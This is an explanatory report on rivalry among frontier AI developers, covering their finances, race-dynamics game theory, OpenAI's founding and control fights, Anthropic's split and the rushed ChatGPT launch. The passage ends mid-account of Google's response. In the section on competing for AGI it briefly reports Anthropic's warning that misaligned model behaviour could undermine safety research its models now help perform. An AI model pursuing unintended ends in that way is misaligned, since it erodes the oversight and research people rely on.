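# Competition between frontier AI developers: rivalry, internal conflict and safety decisions

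## The companies, what they compete for and how competition could affect safety

Frontier AI developers are the few companies whose artificial intelligence (AI) models are among the most capable yet built. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Several of their founders once worked together, and competition between the companies has brought firings, resignations, lawsuits and public feuds, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called "Shakespearean drama" in April 2026.

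People outside the industry have a stake in these quarrels because of what the companies are building. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it gave investors some 94 pages of risk warnings, including one that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If the danger is anywhere near that large, it matters whether a close rival makes a company less careful.

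### The main developers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It is still a private company. In early November 2026 it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026). Parekh (2026) estimated that its revenue run rate, a year's revenue at the current pace, was heading for about $70 billion.

A group of former OpenAI researchers started Anthropic in 2021. The company makes the Claude models and sells mostly to businesses. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, reported that its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A week later, Parekh gave a figure of about $1.2 trillion "on its traded shares", so the two figures may measure different things. He put the company's run rate at $81 billion.

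Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for its AI work largely with advertising revenue. Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta's AI laboratory has its own share price, so both are hard to compare with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023. It has been part of SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, since February 2026. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI segment took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times the previous quarter's figure. This revenue is a poor measure of Grok's popularity because it includes rent that Anthropic and Google pay SpaceX for computing capacity.

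Parekh calls the frontier a two-horse race, and the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic are tied on a model capability index from the research group Epoch AI. But the order has not been stable. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, from April 2026, traced four shifts in well under a year: OpenAI looked unbeatable until the autumn of 2025, Google then pulled ahead with Gemini, Anthropic passed OpenAI in sales to businesses by the spring, and OpenAI closed much of the gap with its next release.

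### What they compete for

Customers can leave quickly. Managers at several large businesses told Axios that their technology departments avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch. A company with a weaker model can therefore lose business within months. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found this disappointing and partly blamed a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's.

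Investors supply the money to build the models, and the sums are far larger than in ordinary software. Anthropic told regulators that its field is among "the most important and capital-intensive endeavors in history" (ABC News, *What to know before Anthropic goes public*, 2026). Listing first looked like an advantage. When Anthropic filed its first papers in June 2026, analysts argued that investors might not have the appetite for two big AI listings at once (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). Later events only weakly support that argument. SpaceX initially raised $75 billion when it listed in June, and Anthropic could still price its shares at $83 in November, above its announced range of $70 to $78 (Milwaukee Sun, *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*). OpenAI has filed confidentially and expects to list in 2027.

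Outside shareholders may press a company to grow faster than its managers think wise, and Anthropic designed its share structure partly with that in mind. It is a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two further protections. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors, and a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will do much for safety. He thinks that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that its members are better suited to general good governance than to AI safety. The arrangement keeps new shareholders from taking control, but Anthropic must still earn enough to pay for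 computing.

Parekh estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy about $895 billion of computing power and OpenAI about $750 billion, roughly eleven years of revenue for each at the current pace. A company that has signed such contracts has to keep growing, and delaying a product is expensive. The Information reported, and Axios repeated, that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, privately questioned whether the company could pay for future contracts if revenue did not grow faster. SpaceX's capital spending on AI was $16.44 billion in a single quarter, more than twice the segment's revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

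Some of these companies also supply computing power to their rivals. SpaceX rents capacity to two of its competitors, and Google supplies computing systems to Anthropic. Google and Amazon each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, based on figures in the Milwaukee Sun. Amazon also sells access to OpenAI's models. When a business picks Claude over Gemini, Google loses a customer but gets part of the money back as a shareholder and supplier. Yet Google was also planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

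Researchers are also scarce, and they hold much of a laboratory's know-how. Those who are unhappy can join a competitor or start one, as Anthropic's founders did. This gives staff some influence over their employers' decisions, including those about safety.

Losing the government's favour can hurt a developer more than losing any single contract. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow all lawful military uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Nolan found that the company had warned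 investors that the dispute over its usage limits could also lead private customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections.

Last, the companies compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though each company defines it a little differently. Being first seems so valuable because of automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If that works well, a company with a small lead could use its systems to widen it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. In the same document, Anthropic acknowledged that its models already do a growing part of its research, including its safety research, and that misaligned behaviour (a model pursuing ends its makers did not intend) "could undermine that work".

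### Decisions that competition could change

Race dynamics are the ways each developer's choices about speed and caution respond to what its rivals do, or to what it expects them to do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", something that makes other dangers more likely or more severe, because they create pressure to release systems before adequate testing. It lists corporate indifference, where a company accepts a known risk for profit, as a separate amplifier. Even a company with no rivals could be indifferent in this way.

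Competition would most directly affect the release date, and so the time available for safety testing, in which the company or outsiders check a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. Launching a month earlier usually means spending a month less on some part of the work, which could be testing. Developers describe their tests, the risks they found and their safeguards in a system card, also called a model card. A hurried company may also publish this card late or leave out details that could help competitors.

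Competition can also weaken a company's safety framework, its published statement of which safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Some frameworks contain conditional commitments, which bind the company only if rivals keep to a similar standard. Competition may also affect how many people and how much computing power a company gives to safety work. It may affect what the company's lobbyists ask of governments too, since a law that binds everyone puts a company at less of a disadvantage than a rule it adopts alone.

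As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access comparable to that of its staff, whatever other companies do. On this reading, it will adopt pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability growth so that safety work and institutions can keep up, only if the rest of the industry does too.

### Two firms, careful or fast

Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason not to. In a simple example, two imaginary firms each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful or fast. The numbers below are arbitrary scores for how well each firm does by its own standards, with firm A's score first.

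| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both careful | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A fast, B careful | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| A careful, B fast | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Both fast | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, firm A does better by going fast whatever firm B does. If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. B faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been careful. This happens even though neither firm has misunderstood the situation, and even a firm certain that its rival will be careful does better by going fast.

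In the stag hunt, a firm that moves fast while the other is careful scores 3, less than the 4 it would get if both were careful, perhaps because its managers think an accident at either company would ruin both. Firm A therefore wants to be careful if B is, and hurries only if it fears that B will. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, caution is worth 4*p* on average and speed is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so caution is better when *p* is above one half. Two firms with the same preferences can therefore end up careful or fast depending on what each believes about the other.

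The remedy depends on which game the firms are in. In a stag hunt, information can be enough. If outside evaluators can show each firm that the other is testing its models, both have reason to slow down, and each would want to keep a promise to be cautious as long as the other is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm gains by breaking that promise, so the scores have to change. A penalty of more than 1 point for going fast would make caution the better choice whatever the other firm did.

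Repetition can also help firms cooperate. Suppose the firms play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and cooperation ends for good if any firm rushes. A firm that rushes gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, while continued cooperation gives each firm 3 per round. Cooperating is then the better choice as long as each firm values the next round at least a third as much as the current one and can tell when the other has rushed. Repetition helps less if a firm expects the race to end soon with one winner reaching AGI, because few later rounds remain.

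The companies' statements are poor evidence of which game they are in. In both games a firm does better when its rival is careful, whatever it plans to do itself, so a chief executive always has a reason to call for mutual restraint. A company's conduct is more informative, especially when it has good reason to think that others are holding back. The table also simplifies the real situation, which involves more than two companies, degrees of caution and managers who disagree about the risks. Formal race models address some of these complications.

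### Weighing the evidence

Internal documents are usually the best evidence of motive, particularly emails and plans that people wrote before a decision and did not expect outsiders to read. But they mostly surface through lawsuits and leaks, and whoever releases them chooses which ones to release. Witnesses under oath can be punished for lying, and opposing lawyers can test their testimony, but they tend to testify years later and to favor one side. Some also have a financial interest. ABC News calculated from the expected share price that each of Anthropic's seven founders was due to keep a stake worth more than $17 billion.

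Filings with financial regulators are good sources for figures because companies are legally liable if the filings mislead, but the figures can still be misread. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, which ABC News took as a sign of how much it was spending. Mowshowitz found in the same accounts that the loss came from revaluing notes (a form of investment that converts into shares) as the company's value rose. Cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion, and the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Mowshowitz's explanation is better, because a company cannot have spent $80 billion and still hold that much of its investors' money. The reported loss therefore does not support the argument that losses force Anthropic to hurry.

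Named sources risk their reputations, and readers can consider their motives. Anonymous sources may know more and have more to lose, but nobody outside the newsroom can check them. A second outlet repeating a report adds no evidence. The Milwaukee Sun took Anthropic's share price from CNBC, which had it from one unnamed person, so both reports relied on the same source. Statements by rivals deserve the most suspicion, unless documents support them or the speaker is admitting something awkward. That includes the claim that competitors would never slow down, which gives the company making it an excuse not to slow down first.

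The main difficulty, even with excellent evidence of this kind, is that nobody sees what a company would have done without rivals. Suppose a developer cuts its testing from three months to two weeks just after a competitor's launch. Competition may be the reason, but the company may also have built faster tests, learned that the longer ones found little, or had impatient leaders who would have cut testing anyway. Rivalry could even have made the company more careful in some respects, since business customers may avoid a supplier whose models misbehave.

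Other evidence can partly substitute for the missing comparison with the same company without its rival. A message from the time that gives a rival's launch as the reason for a new date is strong evidence about that date, though not about the company's general habits. One can compare a company's conduct before and after a competitor appears, but the models and the tests they need also change over that period. Comparing companies that face the same rival helps separate the effects of outside pressure from those of a particular management, although the companies also differ in their finances, customers and legal circumstances. Experiments can remove the rival and hold everything else constant, but no one can run such an experiment on OpenAI or Google.

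## 2010 to 2021: new companies founded to keep others from winning

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when hardly any company admitted to working on AGI. Hassabis hoped to limit the risks by bringing the best developers together in one team, an idea that people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. A single team would have no rivals to race against, but its owner may gain enormous power. Google became DeepMind's owner when it bought the company in January 2014.

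As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics board. The Guardian asked about it repeatedly over the following years, but DeepMind would not say who sat on it, what they discussed or whether it had officially met. In January 2016, Hassabis said only that the board had convened and was "progressing very well". The board may have done useful work, but outsiders could not tell, so it did not reassure people who already distrusted Google.

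Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, testified in 2026 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had said it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as the AI survived, and had called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk told the court that this was why OpenAI exists. He was recalling a private conversation more than ten years later, in a lawsuit he had brought. Emails from the time are better evidence, and they show that Google worried him and his co-founders.

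### OpenAI as the answer to Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed starting a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online collection that combines court exhibits with emails OpenAI chose to publish.

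Altman wanted the new laboratory to support regulation, and he proposed bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. But in their published emails from 2015, none of the founders considers whether a second laboratory would make Google hurry.

DeepMind reacted before OpenAI had announced itself. On 11 December 2015, the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. OpenAI had offered each member of its founding team $175,000. The day after the launch, it raised every salary by $100,000 and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore other offers. Two months later Greg Brockman, a co-founder who had come from the payments company Stripe, asked how far to go in bidding for researchers, and Musk told him to do whatever it took. Musk wrote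 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Hassabis was also angry. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, an online review of Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, quotes Mallaby on Hassabis's anger at Musk and Reid Hoffman, another early OpenAI backer. The two had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, listened to its plans and then used what they heard, after which there was no longer any hope of a single team.

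Competition for researchers also influenced how open OpenAI was. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving away AI research could make the world less safe, since anyone with enough computers could use it. Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to lead OpenAI's research, largely accepted the point. He told the others that it would make sense to become less open as AGI came closer, but that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". The founders were promoting openness in public at the time.

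### The fight for control, 2017 and 2018

By 2017 OpenAI was short of computing power. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, with hardware spending growing exponentially each year, and believed that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. Donations could not cover this spending. In 2015 Musk had insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. But by OpenAI's count, reported by Fortune (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

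In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and suggested that it might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and proposed a for-profit company from 2018 and a government project later. When OpenAI's software beat leading players of the video game Dota 2 in August, Musk called it the "triggering event" for the next step. They all now wanted a company that could take investors' money, but they fell out over who would run it.

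According to messages from the negotiations, Musk demanded between 50 and 60% of the shares. He also wanted to be chief executive and to appoint four directors, against three for his co-founders. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to perhaps sixteen people and leave him with a quarter of the influence. But under the rules he proposed, a new director needed the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of Musk's appointees could have stopped the board from growing.

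Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. Then, on 20 September 2017, they sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from raising the question of control earlier. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "providing free funding for you to create a startup".

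OpenAI and Musk have since given different accounts of these events. OpenAI (2024) says it refused Musk because giving one person control of AGI would have betrayed its mission, and points out that he had already registered a for-profit company for the purpose. Musk says Altman and Brockman turned a charity into a business without his knowledge. In court he quoted from Brockman's private notes, and OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts.

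Those extracts, in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), weaken both accounts. They show Musk in September 2017 discussing how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of company, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he was defending a pure charity. But in November Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that if OpenAI became a for-profit without Musk, Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him in the end. OpenAI says Brockman was worrying about what would follow if he accepted Musk's terms, which he never did. That is a fair reading of some of the lines, but Brockman still expected Musk to have a real grievance if OpenAI went commercial without him, as it did in 2019.

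Altman testified that when the others asked what would happen to Musk's control after his death, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). This detail has weaker support because it does not appear in the published emails from 2017. The trial did not settle whose account was right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

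The founders needed so much money because they feared Google. But Musk's desire for more than half of the shares seems to have had more to do with the co-founders' distrust of one another than with any outside rival.

### Musk leaves and investors arrive

In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired at Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and funding AI research from car sales. He added that if OpenAI could not afford to compete, publishing its research might be making things worse, since Google could copy its advances and apply them at scale. Musk said he was "exactly right". According to OpenAI, its staff did not want to work for Tesla. Musk left the board in February, saying that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla instead. That December he put OpenAI's chance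 of being relevant beside Google at "0%" without drastic change, and said it needed "billions per year immediately".

His former colleagues disagreed with him about OpenAI's odds of success but agreed that it needed billions of dollars. In March 2019 they announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman wrote in his draft of the announcement that OpenAI was making the change because it had not managed to raise enough as a charity and expected to need many billions for computing and staff.

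Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In 2016 it had offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, on the condition that OpenAI promote its products. Musk had felt "nauseous" at that condition, and Microsoft had dropped it. OpenAI could be selective about partners then. By 2019 it was planning to spend far more than donors would give, and the safeguards in its new structure had to constrain investors with much more at stake.

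### The promise to stop competing

In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and added that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". Three months later, OpenAI published a formal promise in its Charter, the company's statement of principles. It feared that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for proper safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building AGI first.

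The Charter gives a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

The promise could make a race safer in two ways. A company that is about to lose has the strongest reason to skip its tests, and the clause would have OpenAI join the leader instead. The leader could also take more time over safety if it believed that OpenAI would not overtake it. But the wording gives the leader little reason to believe this, because the Charter does not specify who judges whether a rival is safety-conscious or whose estimate of the two-year odds counts. In practice, OpenAI would have to decide both that it had lost and that the winner was safety-conscious. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of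 AI capabilities" to have any influence, which gives it a reason to keep competing.

OpenAI kept citing the clause after it took investors' money. In the draft announcement of its capped-profit company, OpenAI repeated that it was willing to merge with another organisation, even if investors got nothing. In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause among the features of the company's structure meant to keep its incentives sound.

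There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked this clause of its Charter. An essay summarised in Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* argues that Anthropic now qualifies and that OpenAI should therefore step aside, but a safety-minded culture meets only half of the condition. Somebody would also have to show that Anthropic was likely to reach AGI within two years, and before OpenAI. It is unclear whether the promise still stands. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave it out, but the Charter was still on the company's website in late June with the clause intact.

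### The split that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei, a former Google researcher, joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its head of research. His team built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. Around the end of 2020, he left with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues, and in 2021 they started Anthropic.

Anthropic's leaders have said that they left OpenAI over safety. OpenAI announced Amodei's departure in December 2020 in friendly terms, without mentioning a quarrel. It said the departing group was planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. In March 2026, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* described a much messier departure in an article that To Vima republished. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, most of whom they did not name.

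Some of the disagreements they describe were about how to handle AGI. In 2016 Brockman argued that AI developers had to tell the whole American public what was coming, while Amodei thought it better to go to the government first. Brockman came to see this as the root of the difference between the two companies. In 2017 he raised the idea of selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia or China was close to treason, and he considered resigning.

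Other disputes were about power and credit. In 2017 Musk asked for a list of what each employee had contributed, and the round of firings that followed horrified Amodei. After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman did not put Brockman or Sutskever in charge. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if he did a bad job. Amodei and his sister kept Brockman off the language-model project. Amodei also resented being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. At a meeting in 2020, Altman accused the siblings of organising complaints about him to the board, which they denied, and the meeting ended in shouting.

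When Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said that he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. These demands were about authority. They may also have been about safety, if Amodei thought he could not protect it under Altman, but on this account he did not ask for a particular test or a slower release. A long memo he wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI was more about principle. It contrasted "market" companies such as OpenAI, which expect to do good by selling useful products, with "public-good" companies, which study the dangers of AGI and try to address them. He wrote that the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. Because he was already leaving, the memo is better evidence of what he wanted Anthropic to be than of why he left.

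The founders of Anthropic broke with people they had worked with for years, and they distrusted Altman and Brockman in particular. Rivalry with Google played almost no part. Much as in 2015, though, people who doubted that the leading laboratory would handle AGI well set up another one.

### Would another careful company help?

Anthropic justifies building frontier models with the belief Altman had in 2015, that somebody will build AGI even if cautious people don't. It argues that it is therefore better to have careful people among the leaders, where they can study the dangers in the most capable models, which may behave differently from small ones. It also argues that governments are more likely to listen to a company that knows the technology at first hand.

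The company can also change what its rivals do. If it adopts a new safety test and still sells its models, competitors can no longer say that the test is impractical, and their customers, employees and regulators can ask why they do not use it too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". It depends on outsiders seeing the practice and caring enough to reward it, and on rivals being able to copy it without losing much. A two-week test may spread this way, but a decision to hold back a profitable model for a year probably will not, because rivals gain more by taking the customers than by following the example.

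Brockman had already expressed this idea in his January 2018 email, saying he wanted OpenAI to be an organisation that "keeps the other actors honest and open via leading by example". Three years later, some of his colleagues left OpenAI, in part to set an example for it.

Critics object that one more strong competitor speeds everyone up. It bids for the same researchers and chips, brings in investors who expect growth, and shortens the lead that might have let the front-runner pause. In the first formal model of an AI race, which Stuart Armstrong and colleagues developed in the 2010s, additional teams can also raise the danger. OpenAI's early history fits the objection fairly well. Its founders set out to make AI safer, but within four years they had pushed up salaries, demanded many times more computing power and turned to investors. Anthropic's defenders can answer that Amodei's group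 would otherwise have kept building models at OpenAI, so the split did not add their talent to the race, though it did add a second organisation that had to raise money and find customers.

An invented example shows why the disagreement depends on how a new company affects the existing ones. Suppose two companies each have an independent 80% chance of being careful, and one careless company is enough to cause a disaster. The chance that both are careful is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If a third company joins with a 95% chance of being careful and the others do not change, the chance that all three are careful falls to about 61%, even though the newcomer is the safest of them. If its example raises the other two companies' chances to 85% each, the figure rises to about 69%. If the extra pressure lowers their chances to 75% each, the figure drops to about 53%.

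So a new company's effect on other developers could easily outweigh its own good intentions. When Anthropic started, people could only guess at that effect. It had no product on sale in 2021, and OpenAI had not yet had to decide whether to copy its practices or beat it to market.

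## 2022 and 2023: ChatGPT and the rush to answer it

OpenAI faced that decision in November 2022. It planned to release a powerful new model, GPT-4, early the next year, and it had several unfinished ideas for a chatbot. Anthropic already had a chatbot but had kept it from the public for months. About two weeks after Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google and Microsoft then rushed out chatbots in response.

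### Two weeks in November

Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) links ChatGPT's release to Anthropic. Four people familiar with the matter told the agency that OpenAI heard about Anthropic's chatbot in late 2022, and that Altman immediately ordered staff to fast-track a competing one. According to the fuller text in Daily Sabah, some employees had been building a "super-assistant" on the company's best models, while John Schulman, a co-founder, worked separately on a chat interface. OpenAI had considered launching the assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. After the rumours arrived in mid-November, Altman wanted whatever could be ready soonest. One of the four put it as "We got to ship this in two weeks". ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

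Reuters' four sources are anonymous, and they spoke more than three years later, when both companies were preparing to sell shares. But much of their account had already appeared in a February 2023 New York Times column by Kevin Roose, which Picciano reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (2023). Citing three people with knowledge of OpenAI, Roose described the same sudden order and two-week deadline. He reported that some executives feared rivals would upstage them with chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and that they also thought releasing an older model would bring in feedback for improving the new one. He did not say which rivals they feared. The deadline and the fear of being beaten are therefore well supported, but the claim that Anthropic triggered the order depends on Reuters' four sources.

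OpenAI's leaders have explained the launch differently. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that the company wanted to practise running a chatbot for large numbers of people before GPT-4 arrived. He did not mention a rival. In an earlier Forbes interview, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he said of ChatGPT that "none of us were that enamored by it". Forbes reported that Altman had shelved the chatbot that autumn in favour of more specialised tools. He changed course when those failed to catch on inside the company and Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the start-up Stability AI, set off a boom in AI products.

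These explanations can all be partly true. Brockman's explains why OpenAI would release a weaker model first, but not why it had to do so in two weeks, since practice in January would have been nearly as useful. Microsoft may have added to the hurry. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, excerpted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion. But Musk's lawyers had good reason to stress commercial motives, and a free chatbot was an unlikely way to meet a revenue target.

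If OpenAI had kept to its March plan, the public would have got its chatbot about fifteen weeks later. Rivalry therefore brought the boom forward by months, probably not years. Rushing out ChatGPT was also less dangerous than rushing out GPT-4 would have been, because ChatGPT ran on an older model, and Brockman says OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test it.

The directors had no chance to weigh any of this. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, testified that the board learned of the launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, told the court that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Altman may not have thought the launch important enough to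 report. He called ChatGPT "an early demo" that day, and some employees expected it to bore people, but it had more than 30 million users by February.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. The company explained in a March 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and was wary even of demonstrating what the newest models could do. In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors praised the delay in a paper for a Georgetown University think tank. In a passage quoted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, they contrasted it with the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

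Anthropic gave this explanation itself, after the event. A young company might also have held back because it lacked the computers or staff to serve the public. Whatever the reason, the delay meant that Anthropic gave up the chance to have the first hit chatbot and, according to Reuters, spent about three years catching up.

Anthropic's restraint was also limited. In the same essay, it said it had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Once OpenAI had publicly shown what a chatbot could do, Anthropic could no longer prevent much by waiting. It launched Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-4.

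If Reuters' sources are right, Anthropic did little to slow anyone else by holding Claude back, because a rumour that Claude existed was enough to make OpenAI hurry. As with the firms in the stag hunt, each company's caution depended on what it believed about the other. OpenAI heard that Anthropic had a chatbot, but could not tell how long Anthropic was prepared to wait. A public promise not to release Claude before some date might have calmed Altman, but he might equally have used the date to work out how long he had to release a chatbot first.

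### "Before Stability or someone else does"

Altman was already considering how to deter competitors before he heard about Claude. On 1 October 2022 he wrote to OpenAI's board about releasing a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought it would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) published the passage after it emerged in Musk's lawsuit.

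The plan makes commercial sense because a start-up that hopes to sell access to a model has little to offer investors if a better-known company gives away an equivalent one. It might also help safety, since fewer developers could mean less pressure to rush, though Altman did not give that reason in the published passage. But a model that anyone can download cannot be recalled if it turns out to be dangerous.

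His colleagues disagreed about how far to go. In text messages from 2022 that Heath reproduces, Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open models as a "side show" and "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, also saw open models as a way of "reducing competition". But she objected to rushing one out in a couple of weeks, no matter what, in response to a rumour about Stability. She said this was "not in line at all with my motivations". OpenAI did not release an open language model until August 2025.

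That same October, the leaders discussed their investors. Reid Hoffman, an early backer, had co-founded a competitor called Inflection, and Sutskever felt betrayed. Altman wrote that OpenAI was now strong enough to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to fund competitors. These messages are better evidence than the later recollections about ChatGPT because the leaders wrote them at the time, for one another. They concern other decisions, so they cannot prove why ChatGPT came out when it did, but they strongly suggest that Altman was thinking about rivals.

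### Google drops its caution

Google had a capable chatbot model, LaMDA, well before ChatGPT appeared, but had let the public try it only in narrow demonstrations. Google had more to lose than OpenAI did, because a chatbot that made things up could damage both people's trust in its search engine and the search business that brought in most of its money.

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. The decision changed the agenda of an executive meeting on product safety, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Four safety reviewers working for Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had spent weeks preparing for the meeting when he told them, on a Friday shortly before Christmas, that they needed new slides. Walker had to persuade the Advanced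 Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives, to "throw off their customary caution". Google also set up a fast-track review for AI projects, according to News Sniffer's *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment*, an archived interview from the spring of 2023. Management had declared a "code red", though Pichai insisted that he was not the one who declared it.

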